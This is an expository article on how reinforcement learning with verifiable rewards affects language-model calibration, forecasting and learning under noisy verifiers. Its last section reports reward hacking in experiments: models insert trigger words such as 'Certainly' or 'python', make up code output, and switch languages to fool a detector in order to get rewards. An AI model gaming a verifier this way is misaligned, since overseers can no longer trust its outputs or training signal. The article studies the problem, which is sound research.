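Ma and colleagues offer a stronger explanation. In their mode-collapse proposition, they state that without a term that rewards entropy, any policy that maximizes expected accuracy must assign probability 1 to a single response. If this were true, maximizing expected accuracy would require extreme confidence.

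As stated, the proposition is false. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. A model that always uses algebra has an expected accuracy of 1, and so does one that uses each method half the time. The proof relies on a theorem that guarantees only that at least one optimum lies at a corner, where one response has all the probability. According to the paper's own appendix, any spread over correct responses achieves the same maximum. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves this explicitly.

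Concentration on one correct response must therefore come from how training changes the probabilities. Suppose the algebra solution has a probability of 50%, the geometry solution 30% and a wrong answer 20%. Both correct solutions have an advantage of 0.2. But the model samples algebra more often, so the expected push on its score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, compared with 0.06 for geometry. After one update with a step size of 1, the ratio of algebra's probability to geometry's grows from 1.67 to 1.73. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) describes the idealised limit of this process as winner-take-all.

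Chen and colleagues analyse a different update rule, which multiplies each solution's probability by e^(ηA) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Under this rule, two solutions with the same advantage A keep the same ratio of probabilities. The result differs even though the reward is the same under both rules, so the reward can't be what selects the algebra solution.

A model can also concentrate on one correct solution without being overconfident. In this example, a model that has settled on algebra is right to be sure of its answer. Its token-based confidence may rise only because it no longer divides probability between two routes to the same result. Even if the proposition were true, it would not explain confidence in wrong answers unless the model also began to concentrate on one solution when answering other questions.

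### Do accuracy and calibration pull in opposite directions?

Ma and colleagues' second theoretical result concerns a conflict between two goals. They consider one question, with a fixed confidence attached to each possible response, and make two main assumptions. The model is overconfident, so its average confidence exceeds its accuracy, and its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones. They also assume that the calibration loss grows as confidence moves further above accuracy. They then prove that the direction of change that raises accuracy and the direction that lowers calibration error point against each other, in the sense that their inner product is negative. (They use the Fisher metric, which measures changes by their effect on the policy's probabilities.)

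Suppose a model gives a right answer half the time, with a confidence of 0.9, and a wrong answer half the time, with a confidence of 0.8. Its accuracy is 0.5 and its average confidence is 0.85. If training moves 10 percentage points of probability from the wrong answer to the right one, average confidence rises to 0.86, although better calibration seems to require lower confidence.

But accuracy has also risen, to 0.6, so the gap has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.26. The proof doesn't account for this because its calculation of the change in calibration error holds accuracy fixed. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so moving probability from wrong to right answers in this way can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy.

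The conflict arises in a training method that treats measured accuracy as a fixed target and adjusts confidence by changing which answers the model gives. The proof does not show that higher accuracy must worsen calibration, and it can't explain the rise in confidence during GRPO training, because it assumes that the confidence attached to each response stays the same. Ma and colleagues' remedy, DCPO, trains the answer and the stated confidence with separate rewards.

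### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers instead of rewarding its own attempts. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs in the data. SFT therefore encourages calibrated probabilities, at least on questions like those in the training data.

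In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with SFT, GRPO and DPO (which learns from pairs of better and worse answers). For multiple-choice and classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For other tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". They averaged the results over seven tasks.

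| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly better on every measure. With GRPO, ECE fell slightly and AUROC hardly changed, although the paper's abstract describes GRPO as degrading the reliability of confidence. ECE fell about as much as accuracy rose, so GRPO seems to have left the existing overconfidence largely in place. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have caused some of that overconfidence.

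Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found a similar pattern with three sizes of Qwen3 on four datasets. GRPO was more accurate than SFT in 11 of the 12 combinations. In all 12, SFT had the lowest ECE, followed by GRPO and then the starting model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the 8-billion-parameter model's figures were as follows:

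| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.5% | 16.8% |
| SFT | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GRPO | 83.8% | 14.8% |

Accuracy plus ECE, the upper limit on average confidence, is about 97% before GRPO and 99% after it. Confidence had little room to rise.

Yaldiz and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of the token that states the final decision. When they sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, this probability was above 0.99 in between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses, whether or not the decision was right. They correctly conclude that GRPO had no calibrated responses to reinforce, but a right/wrong reward would not have favoured such responses even if they had existed.

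They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to the opposite decision. The model switched its decision in 92% to 100% of cases and was still almost certain of it. The final token therefore mostly reflects the conclusion of the reasoning before it. The SFT models answered without reasoning first, so they made the decision at the final token. Some of their advantage in calibration may come from this difference in format rather than from the training method.

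### Reward models that prefer confident text

The rewards discussed so far neither favour nor penalise confidence. In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model, a network that imitates human preferences, can favour confident answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* by adding a random confidence score to two copies of the same answer, from 7 to 10 in one and from 0 to 3 in the other.

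One reward model, ArmoRM, scored the high-confidence copy of a good answer higher in 2,884 of 2,973 cases. It did the same for answers that the dataset marked as worse in 2,598 of 2,972 cases. The bias could also outweigh quality. ArmoRM scored the worse of two answers higher 8% of the time without confidence scores, and 59% of the time when the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence. A DPO-trained model, which can also serve as a reward model, had a much weaker bias, scoring the high-confidence copy higher about 60% of the time.

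Training against a biased reward model does not always increase overconfidence. Leng and colleagues trained two language models with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, and tested each with two prompting styles on six datasets. Expected calibration error was higher than in the original supervised fine-tuned models in 11 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 13.

Ordinary PPO training did not require the models to state their confidence, so the bias had few opportunities to affect what they learned. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included that requirement, ECE rose in 15 comparisons. For Llama3-8B answering CommonsenseQA directly, accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, but the upper limit on its average stated confidence rose from 93% to nearly 100%. AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.51, so its stated confidence had become almost useless for finding errors.

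## Why can training on chance outcomes turn a 70% forecast into near certainty?

A right-or-wrong reward gives a language model no reason to admit doubt. One remedy is to ask the model for a probability and base the reward on that, which suits questions whose outcome is partly random. For example, a verifier can correctly record that a bill passed even though the best forecast a month earlier was 70%. Several reward formulas make 70% the best answer in such a case. GRPO can still train the model to answer 99%, because dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes which forecast earns the most.

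### Scores that reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is strictly proper if a forecaster can earn the highest average score only by reporting the event's true probability. Two examples are the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and the Brier score with its sign reversed.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the forecaster reports q. The average log score is

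0.7 × log q + 0.3 × log(1 − q)

For an event with a 70% chance, the slope of the expected log score at forecast q is 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q). This is positive below q = 0.7 and negative above it, so the honest forecast of 0.7 has the highest expected score. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by misreporting. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecast of 0.7 would lose 0.42 on average and a forecast of 1 only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

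A proper scoring rule favours honest forecasts only over many outcomes. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, point out that a forecast of 0.7 can be calibrated only in aggregate, since about 30% of such events should not happen. On a single question, a worse forecast can score better by chance. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of a die. Whenever it lands on six, a forecaster who was certain of a six scores better than one who correctly said 1/6.

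For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.9 gets a log score 0.25 higher than a forecast of 0.7 when the event happens, and 1.10 lower when it doesn't. The 0.7 forecast scores higher on average only because the less frequent loss is so much larger than the more frequent gain. A training method therefore has to preserve the sizes of the rewards, not just their order.

### How the division reverses the preference

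GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, which does no harm here, and then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The table shows both steps for a group with one forecast of 0.7 and one of 0.9.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score of 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| Log score of 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |
| Advantage of 0.9 without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
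| Advantage of 0.9 with the division | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Two different rewards always lie one standard deviation from their mean, so the division turns the higher one into +1 and the lower one into −1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the advantages therefore depend only on which reward is higher. The forecast of 0.9 earns the higher reward 70% of the time, so its average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, while the honest forecast averages −0.4.

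A forecast of 0.99 would also get +0.4 on average against 0.7, although its average log score is far worse, at −1.39. Even if the event had only a 51% chance, the higher of two forecasts would get +0.02 on average. With groups of two, training therefore favours the most extreme forecast on the more likely side, even if that side is only slightly more likely.

### Why the forecasts keep moving outwards

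Larger groups retain some information about the size of the rewards, but the bias remains. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that in very large groups the division in effect changes the probabilities that the model learns to report. The new target for each outcome is proportional to

true probability of the outcome / standard deviation of the scores if that outcome occurs

Suppose the forecasts in a group cluster closely around the honest 0.7. A small change in a forecast changes its log score in proportion to 1/0.7 if the event happens and 1/0.3 if it doesn't, so the scores are 2.33 times as spread out when the event doesn't happen. GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, which removes this extra spread and so weakens the penalties for overconfidence relative to the rewards for higher forecasts. This effectively multiplies the true odds of 7 to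 3, or 2.33, by another 2.33. The resulting odds are 5.44, so GRPO trains an honest forecaster as if the event had an 84% chance.

Once the forecasts reach 84%, the scores are 5.44 times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, and the target rises to 93%. It then rises to 97% and keeps moving towards certainty. The forecasts drift like this unless the event's chance is exactly even, but they move more slowly when the chance is close to 50%. At 55%, for example, the odds grow by a factor of only 1.22 each time.

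The same factors apply to the Brier score and to any other smooth proper rule, at least when the forecasts are closely clustered. A rule makes honest forecasting optimal only if small errors change the score in these proportions.

Bereket and Leskovec found a feedback loop by simulating groups of 1,000 forecasts for an event with a 70% chance. When the forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, GRPO estimated their advantages almost correctly. When they clustered around 0.7, it overestimated the advantage of higher forecasts, and the error was larger when nearly all the forecasts were close to 1. Training therefore makes overconfident forecasts more common, which strengthens the bias that favours them.

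Without the division, the average advantage is (G − 1)/G times the true one, where G is the number of forecasts in the group. For a group of four, that is 75%. This changes how far each update moves the model on average, but not which forecast it moves the model towards.

A right-or-wrong reward on a yes-or-no question avoids this bias because the rewards have the same spread whichever answer is correct. With that reward, the division mainly changes how much each question counts. According to Bay and Yearick, GRPO gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Under their formula for large groups, an improvement on a question the model gets right 5% of the time counts about 2.3 times as much as the same improvement on one it gets right 50% of the time.

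When an event has more than two possible outcomes, the division can cause overconfidence, but Ye and colleagues show that it can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on how spread out the scores are under each outcome.

### Simulated questions and a gene screen

Bereket and Leskovec tested the effect in 2025 with two experiments that used the log score as the reward. For the first, the toy forecaster mentioned earlier, they created 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random probability of "yes", and drew every answer by chance. The model received only the category and output one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99.

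In the second experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted the results of real biological experiments. Researchers had used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down one gene at a time in human cells. The model estimated the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a pattern of gene activity, which the prompt described by 15 marker genes. The test genes were not in the training data.

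The experiments also included two algorithms that don't divide by the group's standard deviation. PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a separate network, and RLOO compares it with the average reward of the other answers in the group. AUROC here compares forecasts for "yes" cases with forecasts for "no" cases, and accuracy is again the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%.

| Algorithm | Simulated ECE | Simulated AUROC | Simulated accuracy | Gene screen ECE | Gene screen AUROC | Gene screen accuracy |
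|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

In the simulation, GRPO pushed the forecast to 0.99 for every category with a probability above 50% and to 0.01 for every category below 50%. A forecaster that is 99% sure but right 75% of the time has a gap of 0.24 between confidence and accuracy, which is almost exactly the measured ECE. AUROC fell because a category with a 55% chance got the same forecast as one with a 95% chance. Accuracy did not fall because each forecast stayed on the correct side of 50%.

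Clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of an update, did not cause the overconfidence. In the simulation, GRPO's ECE was 0.239 without clipping, with the usual limit, and with a much tighter one, while the other algorithms' ECE never exceeded 0.008.

The gene-screen comparison is slightly unfair to GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated it at the training step where the other three algorithms performed best on validation data, although GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO sooner might have reduced its ECE, but it would not have removed the bias.

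This bias can arise even when the events aren't random. Each simulated question had one fixed answer, and the answers looked random only because the model couldn't distinguish the questions within a category. A model rewarded for its stated confidence in factual answers can therefore develop the same bias if it can't distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones.

### Forecasts of real events in 2025

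*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in forecasts of world events. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The model read news headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw the questions in chronological order and only once each, because repetition would have let it memorise the outcomes.

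With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the forecasts were in the 0–10% or 90–100% range, compared with 7.9% without the division. Many of the ordinary GRPO forecasts were exactly 0 or 1, and in one case the model wrote that the probability was 1 "unless I'm missing something". Some events are close to certain, so these shares don't measure calibration directly, but the difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

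Training was still unstable without the division, and some of the model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into fragments. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for such text and trained on another 100,000 automatically generated questions. After that, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme. The table gives results on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, and its two trained entries come from these larger runs. ReMax is another algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

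| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes clearly improved both accuracy and calibration, but market prices remained much better. The larger runs also changed the data and the penalties, so the table does not show how much of the improvement came from removing the division.

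### Learning from outcomes or from probabilities

If chance outcomes cause the problem, a trainer could use the probability itself as the target instead. The reward for a given forecast would then not depend on luck. Dividing the rewards would also stop distorting the target, because each question would have only one set of rewards to rescale.

Levy compared the two approaches on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One version rewarded a small language model for getting close to the answer. Another treated the answer as a percentage, drew a yes or no with that probability, and rewarded the model for getting close to 100 for a yes or 0 for a no. After 512 examples, the model gave the exact answer about 75% of the time in the first version and 65% in the second. A model rewarded only for correct formatting did so about 67.5% of the time, so training on chance outcomes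 was, if anything, slightly worse than training with no feedback on the answer.

The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from noise and how much from the bias, because Levy kept the division. A note added to the thesis in October 2026 expresses regret about this and says it weakens the results for outcome-based training.

The division also doesn't always lead to extreme forecasts. When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real events, the models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributes to noise.

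Nobody knows the true probability of most real events, so Levy used Polymarket prices as a substitute. This worked much better, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters came closer to the market's probabilities than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far larger model from 2024. But a forecast can match the market and still be inaccurate. Xu and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between variance and bias, since outcomes are authoritative but noisy, while prices can reflect thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes.

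### Training forecasters in 2026

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search for news and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events. They trained it with and without the division under each of two rewards and kept everything else the same. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is not comparable with the scores above. They scored 3,188 forecasts and gave invalid ones the worst possible score.

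| Training reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier score | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log score | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log score | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The two runs with the log reward give the cleaner comparison because they produced almost the same number of invalid forecasts. With the division, the trained model's Brier score was 0.779, worse than the untrained model's 0.731 and about as bad as the 0.771 from giving every outcome the same probability. Training on the log score therefore made the forecasts worse on the Brier score, even though both are proper scoring rules.

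Among forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount. Most of the damage was to calibration rather than to the model's ability to tell likely from unlikely outcomes. The forecasts had become too confident, as in the yes-or-no experiments.

Ye and colleagues left out the division in their main system, which reached a Brier score of 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. To find the source of the gain, they gave the trained and untrained models the same news articles, and the trained model's Brier score was better by about 0.06. Articles found by the trained model improved a reader's score by only 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the improvement came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

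The choice of proper scoring rule also matters, even though every such rule favours the same honest forecast. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five rules and without the division. On 965 new yes-or-no questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 and an ECE of 0.110. Training with either the Brier score or the log score lowered the Brier score to 0.165, but the ECE fell to 0.057 with the Brier score and 0.043 with the log score.

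A rule that concentrates on errors near 50% did much worse, with a Brier score of 0.173 and an ECE of 0.095. Only 28.5% of the events happened, so many good forecasts were well below 50%, where this rule gives a weak learning signal. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so the small differences between the better rules may be due to chance.

*FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on events that are still undecided. The agents search for information, make forecasts and receive a reward based on the Brier score once the outcomes are known. Their forecasts improved over consecutive days of training with GRPO.

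### Bots and professional forecasters

Language models in general have become much better forecasters since the 2025 experiments. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professionals on the same questions. A score of 0 is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026.

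In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that in the latest round the bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly concluded, from a separate benchmark, that AI models likely match people with an exceptional forecasting record.

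These contests don't show that reinforcement learning on outcomes caused the improvement. According to its maker, for example, the bot that won in the spring combined several general-purpose models with extensive news searches. The contests also rank forecasters by overall score, which rewards knowledge as well as calibration. A bot can therefore match professionals on average and still be overconfident on some kinds of questions.

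## When do verifier errors slow learning, and when do they reverse it?

The verifiers discussed so far recorded outcomes correctly, even when the outcomes depended on chance, but real verifiers also make mistakes. A program that compares final answers may reject "0.5" because the answer key says "1/2", and a set of software tests may accept a program that fails on inputs nobody tested. Whether such mistakes only slow learning or train the model to be wrong depends on how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers, and on whether the model can learn to trigger the verifier's mistakes.

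### Two error rates and their difference

A verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The difference, J = TPR − FPR, is called Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

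*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of J determines the direction of learning if errors strike at random. Suppose a question has one right answer and one wrong answer, and the model gives the wrong one with probability p. The average reward is

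q = TPR × (1 − p) + FPR × p = TPR − Jp

Since each reward is 0 or 1, the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, GRPO therefore gives these average advantages:

right answer: (TPR − q)/σ = Jp/σ

wrong answer: (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

The model calculates p from a score z, and a higher z makes the wrong answer more likely. In the basic update, a sampled wrong answer changes z by (1 − p) times its advantage, and a sampled right answer changes it by −p times its advantage. Weighting these by how often the model gives each answer, the expected change in z is −(J/σ)p(1 − p). A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so with a step size of η

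dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. If J is zero, p has no systematic trend. The equation also implies that a model that never gives the right answer can't learn it, because p doesn't change when it is exactly 1.

### Two verifiers that both produce certainty

The table applies the equation to two verifiers, starting from a model that is wrong half the time. Time is in units of 1/η.

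| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| FPR | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| J | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Time until one answer has a probability of 95% | 22 | 124 |
| Share of wrong answers at that point | 5% | 95% |
| Policy entropy at that point | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Training reward, from start to that point | 0.55 → 0.775 | 0.45 → 0.495 |

Both policies become nearly deterministic, one about the right answer and the other about the wrong one. Their entropy is the same, so we can't infer the sign of J from how certain a policy is. We can't infer it from the trend in training reward either, because the reward rises in both cases. A final reward near 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it could come from verifier B or from a strict verifier that accepts half of the right answers and no wrong ones.

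According to Rad and colleagues, noise delays learning when J is positive but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps. This estimate is correct while the model is wrong about half the time, but their equation implies a longer delay later in training. Training with Verifier A takes 2.7 times as long as training with a perfect verifier to reduce wrong answers to 5%, and about 4.6 times as long to reduce them to 1%. The delay grows because, with a perfect verifier, σ shrinks towards zero as the answers become uniformly right, and dividing by σ keeps the updates large.

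Noise can also change the model's final accuracy. Many training runs include a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues find that with this penalty, p settles at a level between 0 and 1 that depends on J, so a noisier verifier leaves the model less accurate however long it trains.

### How wrong answers compete

A question usually has several possible wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, wrong answer X 30% and wrong answer Y 10%. With a perfect verifier, and leaving out the division by σ, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.6. The model samples X three times as often as Y, so one update with a step size of 1 lowers X's score by 0.18 and Y's by 0.06. X is then 2.66 times as likely as Y, down from 3 times.

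Rad and colleagues prove that, when J is positive, the remaining wrong answers spread out until they are equally likely, while the most probable right answer displaces the other right ones. When J is negative, the remaining right answers even out instead, and the most common wrong answer displaces the other wrong ones until the model always gives it. Asking the same question several times would then produce complete agreement on a wrong answer. The proof treats each question separately, so it doesn't cover how certainty can spread to other questions through shared weights.

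GRPO also estimates its averages from a small group of answers, which adds sampling noise to every update. Rad and colleagues compare this noise to genetic drift, the chance variation in how common a gene is in a small population. The noise's typical size is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size, and the noise vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1.

When J is zero, only this random part remains. Their equation then has the same form as the standard model of genetic drift, in which one variant eventually takes over with a probability equal to its initial share. A model that starts with 30% wrong answers would have a 30% chance of ending up with only wrong answers and a 70% chance of only right ones. It would become certain either way, even though the verifier had given it no information about which answers were right.

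### The coding experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They ran real tests on each program and then changed the results at random to produce chosen error rates. They trained for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight answers and no penalty for moving away from the original model, and did five runs per setting. The table shows accuracy on 594 problems kept out of training.

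| J | TPR | FPR | Accuracy on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matched the sign of J in every setting. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was too short to show that noisy and perfect verifiers lead to the same final accuracy.

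In the two settings with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say this supports their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress in the setting that did worse, where the verifier never rejects a right answer. Their main equation explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, σ is much smaller for the verifier that rejects many right answers, so learning in large groups should be about 2.3 times as fast as with the verifier that accepts many wrong ones.

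At J = −0.1, accuracy fell much faster than the equation predicts. At the starting accuracy, it should fall at about a fifteenth of the speed at which it rises with a perfect verifier. Instead, it fell by 12.6 points, more than the 8 points it gained with the perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write longer answers, some of which exceed the length limit and get no reward even if they would have been right. That would have pushed J further below zero.

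### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

In that experiment, the chance of an error depended only on whether the program was right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls such errors random. A systematic error depends on the question or on some property of the answer, such as a word or a format. A model can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the verifier's error rates can change during training even if the verifier does not.

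Egashira and colleagues used sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because they could check every answer exactly. They trained two models for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and programmed different errors into the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
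| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The reported outcomes are delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with a verifier that rejected half of its correct answers.

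Models can learn to get around systematic false negatives. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misidentify the language of its answers.

When the verifier accepted approximate answers, accuracy plateaued. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so almost all answers in a group earned the same reward and gave the models no further signal to learn from.

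The trigger words had different effects because each came with its own habit. With "Certainly", the models put the word in front of their usual reasoning. They kept most of their arithmetic skill but stopped improving once every answer earned a reward. With "python", they wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. Training rewarded this habit until it replaced the reasoning that had produced right answers. In one example, the model gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

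This collapse does not fit the theory for random errors. The "python" verifier never rejects a right answer, so its TPR is always 1 and its J can't be negative. Suppose 90% of a model's answers use ordinary reasoning, and 20% of those are right. The other 10% contain "python", and 5% of those are right. The verifier accepts about 12% of wrong answers, so J is 0.88. But every "python" answer earns a reward of 1, while ordinary answers earn 0.2 on average. Training therefore makes "python" answers more common, and if all answers come to contain "python", accuracy falls from 18.5% to 5%.

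### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

Egashira and colleagues use a trigger's conditional advantage to predict whether the trigger leads to a plateau or to collapse. They define it as the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had with a perfect verifier. In the invented example, 5% of the "python" answers are right, compared with 18.5% of all answers. The standard deviation of the true rewards is 0.388, so the conditional advantage is (0.05 − 0.185)/0.388 = −0.35 for large groups.

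They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even if they were rare, because they spread along with correct reasoning. Among triggers with a negative conditional advantage, common ones tended to cause collapse and rarer ones tended to disappear. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering, while "let me verify" disappeared as correct reasoning displaced it.

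A low error rate at the start of training therefore offers little protection. When the verifier accepted half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen's accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, but a trigger that initially affected few answers could eliminate nearly all of its accuracy. In another test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of approximate answers the verifier accepted by allowing errors in only one direction. The verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models performed worse, especially OLMo. A likely reason is that the one-sided range taught them to estimate consistently too high or too low.

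A model can't exploit a trigger it never produces. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so its training went about as well as with a perfect verifier. The trigger also has to work often enough, and neither model exploited "python" when the verifier accepted it only half the time.

When one step in ten used a perfect verifier, learning was only delayed in most of the cases where it had plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse took a perfect verifier in every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

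Similar failures occur with verifiers that nobody has sabotaged. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model judged the answers and 94% of the outputs became the words "Thought Process:". They also describe software tests that wrongly accepted some programs. These errors inflated the training reward, but the model did not learn to exploit them, and its accuracy on new problems was unaffected. They conclude that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

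The error rates can also change because the model improves. In one case from the survey, a verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. If it still accepted most right answers, its J would have fallen sharply.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

Some researchers have concluded that RLVR is very tolerant of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed all the rewards for 40% of questions, and that Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. If we treat the reversals as random errors, J is 0.2, so the theory predicts slower learning. At 50%, J is zero and the model did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

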